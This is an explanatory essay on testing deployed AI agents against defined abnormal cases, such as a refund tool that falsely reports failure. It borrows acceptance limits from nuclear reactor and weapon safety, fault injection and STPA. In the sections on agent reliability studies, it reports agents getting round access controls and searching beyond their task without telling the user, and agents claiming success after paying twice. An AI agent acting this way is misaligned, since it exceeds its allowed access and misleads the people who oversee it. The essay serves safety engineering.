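# Bounding the worst failures of deployed AI agents by testing defined abnormal cases

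## What the method is and where it comes from

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents issue refunds, edit databases and run code, so a mistake can cause damage before anyone has reviewed it. One way to limit that damage is to define the abnormal conditions an agent must withstand, set the worst acceptable result for each, and test the agent under those conditions. Engineers have built nuclear reactors and weapons to requirements of this kind for about half a century. The method is newer for AI agents, and parts of it do not apply to them.

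Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a day, none for more than $500. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and calls a refund tool, the software that moves the money. In 1 request in 1,000, or about ten a day, the tool sends the money but reports that it failed. If the agent then retries once, the customer gets two refunds, and the shop can lose $500 on that request and about $5,000 in a day. If the agent keeps retrying until the tool reports success, the shop can lose far more.

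To apply the method, the shop first writes a *case list*, the set of abnormal cases that its requirement covers. An abnormal case is a specified input or state outside normal operation under which the agent must stay within a limit. The shop's list has one entry so far: the refund tool reports failure although the money has been sent. Each case needs an *acceptance limit*, the worst outcome, or the highest probability of a bad outcome, that still counts as passing. The shop might decide that no order may ever receive two refunds, or that the agent may pay twice in at most 1 in 100 false reports. A few hundred trials without a double refund can support the 1 in 100 limit, but no number of trials can show that a double refund will never happen.

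The shop then freezes a version of the system, including the model, instructions, tools and settings, because a test of one version is weak evidence about the next. It then collects the evidence, mostly records of what the frozen system did when testers deliberately caused the listed case.

If the evidence is good enough, the result is a *bound*, a statement that harm stays below a limit, valid only for the listed cases, the tested version and the stated confidence. An agent that passes the false-report case may still pay out on a forged approval that a customer pastes into a message, or behave unexpectedly when the tool never answers. If the shop switches to a newer model, the old result no longer covers its agent.

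### Why an average success rate is not enough

Most published scores for agents are averages that give the share of tasks the agent completes. Suppose the shop's agent pays twice every time the false report occurs. It still handles 99.9% of requests correctly, the same score as an agent that misspells a customer's name once in 1,000 replies and has no other flaw. A tester who draws 500 requests at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no false reports.

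Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They ran each task five times, and the same agent often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another, even with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. One of their two benchmarks simulates customer service. The most common violation on that benchmark, across all models, was a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models committed fewer violations overall.

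They also computed a safety score, equal to 1 minus the product of an agent's rate of rule violations and their average severity. They kept it out of their overall average because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% would still look good on that average. The separate score has the same weakness, since an agent that commits a violation of the worst grade in 1% of runs scores 0.99.

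When they made tools fail on purpose, most models completed nearly as many tasks as before. But that count includes any tasks an agent completed by means that nobody would approve. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents behave when they meet ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a web page that no longer exists, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent did something unsafe of medium or high severity, such as searching places outside its task or getting round an access control. In half of those cases, it did not tell the user.

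In one trial run, an agent found that a text file was missing from a researcher's website, so it guessed at addresses across the site and then copied every text file from the researcher's code repositories. One of those files held a safety benchmark with questions about biological weapons. The model's provider blocked the account, and campus security eventually got involved.

The 65% figure does not estimate how often deployed agents misbehave. In the main set of runs, 120 of every 228 errors were the missing web page, so the total depends heavily on that one scenario, and a language model did most of the grading. Together, the two studies support defining acceptance limits by the harm, here a second payment, and not by whether the agent finishes the task. An agent that gives up and passes the refund to a clerk therefore passes the case, even though it failed its task.

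### Fault, failure, severity

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The usual definition of robustness comes from an engineering glossary, by way of *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998). The term "abnormal state" follows the weapon engineers' "abnormal environment", as defined in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011).

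| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The judged or presumed cause of an error | The tool's false report; also the agent's habit of retrying without checking |
| Error | The part of a system's state that may lead to a failure | The agent's working record shows the refund as unpaid |
| Failure | The event in which the service departs from correct service | The second payment |
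| Severity | The grade of the consequences | Up to $500 for each extra payment |
| Robustness | The degree to which a system functions correctly under exceptional inputs or stressful conditions | How reliably the order ends with one refund despite the false report |
| Abnormal state | A state in which the system need not work fully but must stay safe | Money sent, tool reporting otherwise |

A fault does not always cause a failure. If the agent checks the payment ledger before it retries, the payment is made only once, even though the tool is still broken. The loss requires both a fault outside the agent and one inside it, so a test that triggers the outside fault can reveal the inside one. The second payment is also what Avižienis and colleagues call an unsignaled failure, since no alarm alerts the shop and few customers will report it.

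They say that a specification must state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures "for specified classes of faults and a given use environment". This amounts to a list of cases with acceptance limits. They add that a specification can itself be faulty, for instance if it omits a class of faults that occurs in use.

### Reactors and the design basis

The *design basis* of an engineered system is the set of accidents or stresses that its builders must show it can withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines a *design-basis accident* as a postulated accident that a facility must withstand without losing what it needs to protect public health and safety. The NRC's term *design-basis phenomena* covers natural events, such as earthquakes, tornadoes and floods, that a plant must survive in the same way.

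The rule on loss of coolant uses all the parts of the method. Water cools the fuel rods in a reactor core. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the fuel keeps producing heat, so an emergency system has to replace the water. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the cases as pipe breaks of every size up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe, with coolant pouring from both ends. The operator must calculate enough breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to be assured that the most severe are included, rather than assuming that the largest break is the worst.

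Three of the limits are numerical. The cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, may not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced when hot cladding reacts with water or steam may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and stay cool for as long as its radioactivity requires. The temperature and oxidation limits largely stand in for the requirement on the core's shape, which is much harder to calculate.

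Nobody can test a main pipe break on a working reactor, so the evidence comes from a computer model. The operator must compare the model with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and allow for that uncertainty when comparing the results with the limits, so that there is a high probability of staying within them. If a change to the model, or an error in it, shifts the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F, the operator must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other remedy. An AI agent's operator could adopt almost the same clause, with a change of the underlying AI model as the trigger instead of a 50 °F shift.

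The list leaves out accident sequences that are possible but that designers judged too unlikely to consider fully. The NRC calls these *beyond design-basis accidents*. Engineers still analyse them to learn what a plant can withstand, but the licence does not guarantee that the plant will survive them. The tsunami that flooded the Fukushima plant in 2011 was one of them.

### Nuclear weapons and one in a million

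From the late 1950s, American warheads carried their nuclear material sealed inside, and switches had to prevent a plane crash from causing a nuclear detonation. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and lost two bombs. The breakup and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch kept the firing signal from the explosives, according to an engineer's later memo described in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver, 2014).

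Officials had tried to decide how much risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was acceptable. One military study assumed that the public would accept such explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and arrived at 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs. Nobody could compare the figures that others used, because some gave the chance of a detonation given an accident while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was also often unclear whether a number applied to one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

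Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee between the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, fixed the units in a letter of 14 March 1968. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes it. Before a weapon receives its pre-arm signal, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed:

- in normal storage and operational environments, 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime;
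- in abnormal environments, 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per weapon exposure or accident.

A detonation counts if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT. Abnormal environments include lightning, submersion, and fires of fuel or missile propellant. Donnell adds crushing, shock and stray electricity, and tells designers to assume that these occur together, or one after another in the worst possible order. In an abnormal environment, the weapon must stay safe but doesn't have to work.

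The second limit assumes the accident has happened, so nobody can meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. The shop faces the same choice of units. "At most 1 double payment in 100 false reports" and "at most 1 in 100,000 requests" describe the same agent as long as false reports affect 1 request in 1,000. If the tool gets worse and false reports affect 1 request in 50, only the limit per false report still describes the agent.

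Neither the accident record nor testing could show that the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident was as low as one in a million. The United States had 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents and no nuclear detonation, but if every accident had carried a 9% chance of detonation, a run of 32 without one would still happen about 1 time in 20. The evidence is weaker still because several of the 32 involved weapons with no nuclear material inserted. Wolfgang estimates that showing it by testing would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the laboratories would ever build. Donnell goes further and calls it "impossible to test-in safety", because no number of destructive tests covers the uncertainty about which accident will happen.

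Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of the whole weapon system, changed what it tested. Engineers had assumed, for instance, that soldered joints would open in a fire and that a short circuit would leave a weapon dead. They burned and broke components to find out. Circuit boards melted and connected to the wrong places, and impact could force switches closed. The safety department put the wreckage in a "burned board room" and showed it to managers and visiting officials. Out of this came a design approach with three principles:

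- *Isolation* keeps energy away from the parts that a detonation needs, by means of barriers and switches.
- *Incompatibility* makes the signal that opens those switches a pattern that no accident is likely to produce. A switch that receives a wrong pattern locks for good.
- *Inoperability* makes some essential part fail permanently before the barriers do.

Inoperability deals with fire, which eventually defeats any barrier. Designers include a part, the weaklink, made of a material that melts well below the temperature at which the protective switches, the stronglinks, give way. Once the weaklink melts, the weapon cannot work. Wolfgang compares the two parts to an ice cream bar and a steel padlock, since the ice cream is gone by the time the padlock softens. The weaklink is passive, so it needs no power and no decision. Engineers can measure its melting point on samples and put it into a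 simulation, which they cannot do with "all possible crashes".

The one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying failure rates. Two safety subsystems that each fail 1 time in 1,000 will both fail one time in a million if their failures are independent. Weaver warns that independence gets harder to secure as designs grow more complex. Fire, for example, attacks both stronglinks at once, so their failure rates can no longer be multiplied and the safety claim depends on the weaklink. Nobody has observed a one-in-a-million rate. It is inferred from tests of the parts and depends on the assumptions used to combine them.

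The weapon designers also came to doubt case lists. Wolfgang recommends designing to general principles rather than to particular accident scenarios, because the principles may also protect against accidents that no engineer thought of. This is a valid objection to relying on listed cases alone. For the shop, the nearest equivalent to a weaklink is a runtime limit, a restriction enforced by ordinary software outside the model. It blocks any second payment on the same order, whatever made the agent attempt it.

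### Feeding software invalid values

Software engineers have their own tradition of fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors in a system's tools, data or state to see how it responds. In the Ballista project, Kropp and colleagues tested 233 functions of POSIX, a standard set of calls that programs use to request services from an operating system. They sorted the functions' inputs into 20 data types and chose 190 awkward test values, such as the largest possible integer or a reference to memory the program had already released. They then tested combinations of these values. For example, the function that reads a file takes three inputs, with 13, 15 and 16 test values, which makes 3,120 tests.

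In tests of ten mature operating systems, both commercial and free, between 42% and 63% of the functions on each system had at least one robustness failure. On average, a function failed 10% to 23% of its tests, depending on the system. On three of the systems, a single function could crash the whole machine. The failure percentages do not predict how often the systems crash in ordinary use, because the tests largely used values that ordinary programs seldom pass.

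Ballista could run so many tests because its acceptance limit was only "doesn't crash, doesn't hang", which a program can check without knowing what the function is for. It therefore could not find silent failures, in which a function should have returned an error but didn't. A double refund is a similar failure, because the shop's software neither crashes nor hangs, and only someone who knows that an order should get only one refund can see that anything went wrong.

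### Where AI agents differ

A list of cases for an agent is always a selection from an open-ended set. The shop's agent, for example, has to read whatever customers write, and they can write an unlimited variety of messages. By contrast, Ballista's testers could cover an interface with 20 data types, and a reactor's list of pipe breaks ends at the largest pipe.

An agent's outputs also vary between runs. In nearly every case that Kropp and colleagues checked, rerunning just the failed test reproduced the failure, but an agent can pass a case once and fail the identical case later. One clean run therefore proves little, and testers have to repeat each case many times.

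Assurance specialists worry most about the missing specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that builders of critical systems such as flight controls first describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. Only then do they specify, build and verify the system. Verification depends on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, and nobody understands learned behaviour that well. A weaklink's material determines the temperature at which it melts, but no comparable law predicts what a language model will do with a false error message, so evidence about agents comes mostly from trials. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey, proposes as future work that trials on rare events, corrupted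 inputs and tool outages replace curated benchmarks, and that agents in power grids, robotics, computing and communications share one test harness.

In aviation, though, Bloomfield and Rushby trace failures to the requirements, and report no accident of a modern aircraft caused by faulty verification. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the requirements did not deal with the hazard of one faulty sensor. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot set the requirements for each use, because it does not know where customers will use the model. For the refund agent, this work falls to the shop, which knows its own ledger and refund tool.

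## Writing a requirement that can be checked

A shop's first draft of a requirement might read, "The agent must handle refund errors safely and escalate to a clerk when appropriate." No test can show that an agent violates this requirement. If the agent pays a customer twice, its builders can say that the tool's false report made the second payment reasonable. If it never contacts a clerk, they can say that escalation was not appropriate. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating agents, calls this a specification mismatch. Classical software tests assume that a requirement states an explicit property of inputs and outputs, but goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context.

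Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools that the claim assumes) and documented evidence. The shop's sentence has none of these, though the shop's case list can supply much of the envelope. The definition of failure is harder to write, partly because Pan and colleagues want it to cover unacceptable methods as well as wrong outcomes. For example, an agent has still failed if it gives the right refund to the right customer by logging in with a clerk's password.

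### Three levels of passing

An agent can come through an abnormal case in three acceptable ways, from the most demanding to the least:

- *Completion*: the agent finishes the task despite the fault. The customer gets one refund and nobody has to step in.
- *Safe hand-over*: the agent stops without doing harm and passes the order to a clerk.
- *Capped harm*: something goes wrong, but the loss stays below a stated amount.

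Which of these to require depends mainly on what the agent can find out. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated office tasks, such as billing customers and sending email, and broke the tools' responses in controlled ways.

Sometimes an action has gone through but the tool has failed to confirm it. If a record immediately shows that the action went through, it is fair to require the agent to finish the task, because it can read the record and do so correctly. Six frontier models, told to do everything exactly once, repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs after a timeout, but in 8% after an error message that wrongly reported failure, as in the refund shop's case.

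A requirement should not demand completion when the first request may still be on its way. The agent checks the ledger, finds no payment and sends another request, and then both arrive. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs. Li proves that better checking cannot remove the problem unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose the first request is lost in one case and late in another. Until the late request arrives, the agent sees the same thing in both cases. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must send the request again, so in the second case it will pay twice if the delay is long enough. The agents that never sent a second request produced duplicates in only 1% of 84 runs. A shop whose payments can be delayed should therefore require a safe hand-over or change the tool. Li also proves that completion becomes possible if every request carries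 an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the payment service recognise a repeat and pay only once.

In a third group of runs, the network delivered one request twice and the agent saw an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check anything. Duplicates followed in 74% of these runs. If the tool doesn't accept a key, the shop can only require a limit on the harm, and software outside the agent has to enforce that limit.

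The requirement must also define a safe hand-over, because an agent that does nothing never issues a double refund. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports a set-up that produced no duplicate actions in 100 runs but left the outcome uncertain in all 100. Another set-up also produced no duplicates and settled the outcome every time. Both would pass a rule against double refunds, so the requirement has to add that every run ends with either a settled order or a clerk who knows the order is unsettled. The shop also needs a limit on hand-overs in ordinary work, or an agent that sends all 10,000 daily requests to clerks would pass every safety case.

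### Conditions that software can check

An *invariant* is a condition that must hold whatever steps the agent took, such as "no order has two refunds". After each run, a program reads the payment ledger, counts the refunds on the order and returns pass or fail. It doesn't need to interpret anything the agent wrote. The agent's own account is poor evidence: Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

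A check of the final balance alone would miss an agent that paid twice and then recovered the second payment. Li counts every action that took effect, including those the agent later undid, because "a refunded double charge was still charged." *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a set of fault tests for agents in business software, uses one program to check the final state and another to check the history of effects. It also distinguishes a call to a tool from the change the call makes. If an agent sends a refund request three times with the same key and the service pays once, the agent has made three calls and one payment, and it should pass.

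An invariant can still be wrong. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) describes a program that checked 156 recorded histories against two specifications. When the specification covered only the tool calls, 6 histories broke the rules. When it also covered what each call was meant to achieve, 20 did, including the same 6. A call can follow the rules for tool calls and still repeat a job that is already done. The refund shop would have this problem if customers could return two items from one order on different days, since two payments of $40 could then be either an error or correct. It would have to count payments per approved refund. In the running example, each order can have only one refund, so counting payments per order is enough.

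Testers should test the checker as well as the agent. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. Li tested a checker with simple scripted agents whose results were known in advance. An agent that always retried had to fail whenever its first request had gone through, and one that reused its request key had to pass.

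### What an AI judge misses

Testers often give the transcript of a run to a second AI model and ask whether the agent behaved safely. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with a grading system that used software rules for safety violations. The judge had the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. It still missed 12 of 27 safety violations (44%) and 15 of 118 failures to recover from errors. Given the server logs as well, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. The judge had the facts and the rule but did not apply the rule reliably, and it sometimes justified the agent's violations.

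Twenty-seven violations is a small sample, and software rules defined them, which gives the software an advantage. However, the researchers report that human reviewers who did not know which method had produced a verdict supported the result. The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fast model, and a stronger one might miss fewer violations. *GroundEval* (2026), which proposes replacing AI judges with software checks, also lists known biases of these judges, which favour an answer because of its position, length or resemblance to their own output. Ye and colleagues tested for the last of these by swapping judges from different companies and found no sign of it.

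An AI judge can do reasonably well on questions that software cannot test. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a study of hostile content in phone apps, software checks of the final state could not settle 76 of the runs examined. An AI judge and a human expert gave the same verdict on 70 of them. The expert followed the judge's written criteria, so the figure measures agreement more than correctness. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) divides the work sensibly. It uses software wherever a tool call, its result or a change of state could prove a violation, and a judge only where someone has to interpret the request or the action.

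The total also excludes any run with an unresolved verdict and no proven violation. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a requirement that limits harm should count these runs as failures, because otherwise an agent's score improves when its behaviour is hard to judge.

The shop can often rewrite a question so that it no longer needs a judge. For example, "Did the agent explain the problem properly to the clerk?" needs a judge, but if the hand-over ticket has fixed fields for the order number, the amount and "payment status unknown", a program can check that the agent filled them in.

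### Severity classes and probability targets

A runaway series of payments should have a lower probability limit than a late refund. Safety engineers sort consequences into classes and allow each worse class a lower probability. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, told aircraft designers that major failures must be improbable and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable". Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, explains that European regulators use "extremely improbable" for failures that nobody expects to happen during the operating life of all aircraft of one type.

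Rabanser and colleagues cite the usual figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 90 million hours. At that rate, the fleet would have an expected 0.09 catastrophic failures over its life.

Makers of industrial protection systems, such as an automatic shutdown in a chemical plant, use *safety integrity levels* (SILs), the highest of which is SIL 4. According to a table from the equipment maker PR electronics, a SIL 4 function that is rarely needed may fail between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed. For a function in constant use, the range is 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million per hour. The British safety regulator HSE does not accept claims of fewer than 1 dangerous failure in a billion hours for systems in constant use. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement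 as a probability below 1 in 100,000, but that is the lowest failure rate in the per-use range, not the highest.

If the shop's agent failed on 1 false report in 10,000, the top of the SIL 4 range, it would make a double payment about once every 1,000 days. If it failed on 1 in 100, it would make one about every ten days.

The shop should not call such an agent "SIL 4", however good its record. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that the standards apply these probabilities only to random hardware faults. The standards treat every software fault as systematic, meaning built into the design, and prescribe development methods instead of a failure rate. An AI agent fits neither category well, since its faults come from its design but its behaviour varies from run to run. A target failure rate per false report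 still makes sense, because testers can cause the false report many times and count the failures.

Separate classes also block a trade that averages allow. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $500 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 both cost $5 on average, but a small shop might not survive the second loss. The refund shop could set its limits like this:

| Class | Outcome after a false report | Highest acceptable frequency |
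|---|---|---|
| Minor | A clerk finishes the order and the customer waits a day | No limit |
| Major | One extra payment of up to $500, or an unresolved order that no clerk knows about | 1 in 100 false reports |
| Severe | Two or more extra payments on one order | Never |

Since trials cannot support "never", the shop has to enforce that limit with software that refuses the payment, and then test the software.

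### A published scoring scheme, tested

Rabanser and colleagues have proposed the most detailed scheme of this kind for agents. They drew four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and defined twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of one task give the same outcome, steps and cost? | For outcomes: the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
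| Robustness | Does success survive tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions? | For each: accuracy under the disturbance ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score) |

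*Compliance* is the share of tasks without a rule violation. Skipping an identity check counts as a violation even if the caller turns out to be the account holder. The *harm score* uses only the tasks with a violation. An AI judge grades the errors, and the worst one in each task receives a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). The harm score is 1 minus the average of these weights.

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because averaging would hide rare disasters. The researchers instead treat safety as a hard constraint that must not worsen, and let the organisation deploying the agent set the minimum values.

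The scheme is useful for comparing models. As acceptance limits, though, the formulas let through failures that the shop cares about.

An agent that fails a task in all five runs has a success rate *p* of 0 but gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1, while an agent that fails one run in five scores 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues defend this on the ground that consistent failures are easier to manage than random ones. That is true for someone looking for the cause, but a shop that wants to limit double payments needs to know *p* itself.

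Fault robustness, the number of tasks an agent completes under faults divided by the number it completes normally, capped at 1, hides rare disasters. Suppose an agent completes 900 of 1,000 requests normally and 900 again when testers break its tools. It scores 1, as it would if it had completed 920 with broken tools. But its 100 failures in the second run may include five new double payments, offset by five other requests that it happened to get right. The ratio counts only completed tasks, so a double payment weighs the same as a refund that the agent forgot to send.

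The score also penalises caution. If faults hit 180 of the 900 requests that the agent would otherwise have completed, and it hands all 180 to a clerk, its score falls to 720 ÷ 900, or 0.8. The researchers' customer-service benchmark compares the final database with a target, so both a hand-over and a double refund would normally count as failures there. Pan and colleagues instead count stopping or escalating as reliable behaviour, at least when an agent notices that its reasoning is incomplete. Sah and colleagues partly avoid the problem by reporting separate rates for duplicate and missing effects. They also score recovery only on tasks that the agent completed in a matching run without the fault, so that an inability to do the task isn't counted as a failure to recover.

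The harm score, where higher is better, can rise when an agent gets worse. An agent that commits 10 violations of the worst grade in 1,000 tasks has a harm score of 0. If it also commits 90 mild violations on other tasks, its harm score rises to 0.675 because the mild violations lower the average severity. The combined safety score does fall, from 0.99 to about 0.97, but it gives the worst grade only four times the weight of the mildest. An agent with 40 mild violations and no others therefore scores 0.99, the same as the agent with only the 10 worst-grade violations. The formula also reduces the severity of some grades. The judge's instructions rate exposure of personal data as "high", at 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the formula counts scores in that range as "medium", at half weight.

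Some of the rules the judge applies would make good invariants. For example, one forbids refunding more than the customer paid, which a program can check by comparing two numbers.

### The requirement for the refund agent

The shop can now replace its first sentence. Like the rest of the example, this version is invented.

1. *System.* The requirement covers one frozen version of the refund agent, including its model, instructions, tools and settings. If the shop changes any of these, the result lapses until it has repeated the affected tests.
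2. *Case.* A customer is entitled to a refund of at most $500. The refund tool sends the money and reports that it failed. The payment appears in the ledger at once, and the agent can read the ledger.
3. *Conditions.* One hour after the run, a program checks that (a) the ledger shows only one refund for the order, counting any that someone later reversed; (b) the order is marked as refunded, or a clerk's queue holds a ticket with the order number, the amount and "payment status unknown"; and (c) no other order has changed.
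4. *Limit.* The agent breaks any of these conditions in at most 1 in 100 false reports, with 95% confidence. Runs that the program cannot settle count as failures.
5. *Cap.* No order ever receives more than one extra payment. The payment system refuses a third refund call for the same order, and a single third payment in testing fails the requirement.

The cap allows a second call because the first may really have failed, and a simple counter cannot detect whether it did. The cap limits the loss to $500 per order. A block that checks the ledger before each payment would prevent the loss, and a shop that has one can lower the cap to zero extra payments.

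The words "at once" in the case also matter. Among Li's agents that checked the record before retrying after a lost confirmation, 0.8% of runs ended in a duplicate when the record was up to date and 13.4% when it could lag. A shop whose ledger runs two minutes behind needs to test a different case.

It is uncertain whether a current model would meet the 1 in 100 limit. On faults that a model can resolve by reading a record, four of the six frontier models Li tested duplicated the action in 0% or 1% of runs, and the other two in 11% and 14%. The margin of error for the best four reaches 9% or 10%, so the shop would have to run trials on its own tool.

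## Choosing the abnormal cases

The refund agent's requirement covers one fault, which the shop already knew about. The shop can look for other faults by working back from the harm it fears, reading records of past failures, and asking people or other AI models to try to make the agent fail.

### Working back from harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method engineers use to find hazards in aviation and autonomous vehicles. It treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of broken parts, which suits software that can do harm while every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

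The analyst begins with losses and hazards. A *loss* is anything the people involved find unacceptable, such as a shop losing money or a customer not receiving money the shop owes. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. The refund agent's hazards include an order having received more than its approved refund, and an approved refund being unpaid without any clerk knowing. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it doesn't specify the unsafe condition, and against naming the failure of a part, because that narrows the search too early. Negating a hazard gives a constraint, such as that no order may receive more than its approved refund.

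The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what and which information comes back. Clerks instruct the agent and can stop it. The agent calls the refund tool, which instructs the payment service. The agent receives the tool's reports, the ledger entries and the customer's messages.

Next, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities:

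| How the action goes wrong | For the action "issue a refund" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not take it | An approved refund is never sent | Unpaid |
| The agent takes it when it should not | The agent refunds an order that already has a refund | Overpaid |
| The agent takes it too early, too late or out of order | The agent sends a second request while the first is still on its way | Overpaid |
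| The action goes on too long or stops too soon | The agent is still retrying after the money has arrived | Overpaid |

A single refund call has no duration, so the last row applies only to a retry loop. Leveson and Thomas correctly call the four types provably complete, but the analyst still has to identify the circumstances in which each type does harm. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an action on the list even if a safeguard would catch it, since the safeguard may fail.

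The last step is to explain why the agent might take each harmful action. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts the explanations by where the control loop goes wrong. For a double refund they are:

- The ledger correctly shows the refund, but the agent pays again, perhaps because the customer insists that no money came.
- The money has gone out, but the tool reports a failure.
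- The agent sends one request, but the network delivers it twice.
- The payment service receives one request and pays twice.

The shop knew only about the false report. Thomas illustrates this kind of scenario with the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs unfolded during the descent, as planned, and the vibration made the footpad sensors briefly signal a touchdown. The computer shut down the engines, as its software specified, and the lander fell to the surface at about 50 miles per hour (80 km/h). The safety assessment had looked for failing parts, and no part had broken. It had overlooked a missing requirement to keep the engines running unless the sensors were still indicating a landing.

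Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. They listed what each affected person values and turned each value into a loss. In one scenario, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the colleagues why. This failure requires no attacker or broken tool. The researchers turned the resulting requirements into rules about tool calls, such as a ban on emailing anyone details that should be kept from them. A program then searched every sequence of steps up to a set length and found leaks without the rules and none with them. However, it searched a formal model of the agent, and the result assumes that every piece of data has the correct privacy label.

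STPA's weak point with agents is explaining why the controller would act as it does. On one of Thomas's projects, engineers who knew the system did this in under 15 minutes. Nobody can do the same for a language model. *RL-STPA* (2026), which applies the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, has to reinterpret the steps for that reason. The analysis can identify the false report as a case to test, but only trials can show whether the agent pays twice.

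The analysis also depends on a complete diagram. If the shop forgets to include that its warehouse software can write notes on an order, it will not think of a false or hostile note. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues favour STPA for systems containing AI, but they know of no hazard analysis that guarantees finding every hazard (*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). A language model can do some of the analysis, but using one adds hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such an assistant, and one of the hazards it identifies is a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

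### Reading records of past failures

A shop's own incident record is the best source of abnormal cases. For example, *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) contains 22 incident reports from one agent system in daily use, along with 90 invariants for checking it. A shop with a new agent has no such record and has to use someone else's.

The largest collection so far concerns tools and comes from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a realistic mix of faults for MCP-Injector, their program that deliberately breaks agents' tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers took up to 200 recent problem reports and proposed code changes from each of 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools and joined each item with its discussion into one thread. Filtering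 left 57,240 threads.

An OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then labelled each thread with a type of failure and its persistence. A *permanent* failure recurs on every call until someone fixes it, an *intermittent* one comes and goes in bursts, and a *transient* one clears up by itself. Two researchers labelled 117 threads by hand as a check, and agreement was high. About three quarters of the threads described no failure. The 13,824 with a clear type and persistence divide as follows:

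| Type of failure | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message instead of a result | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Wrong result in the right format | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
| No response at all | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
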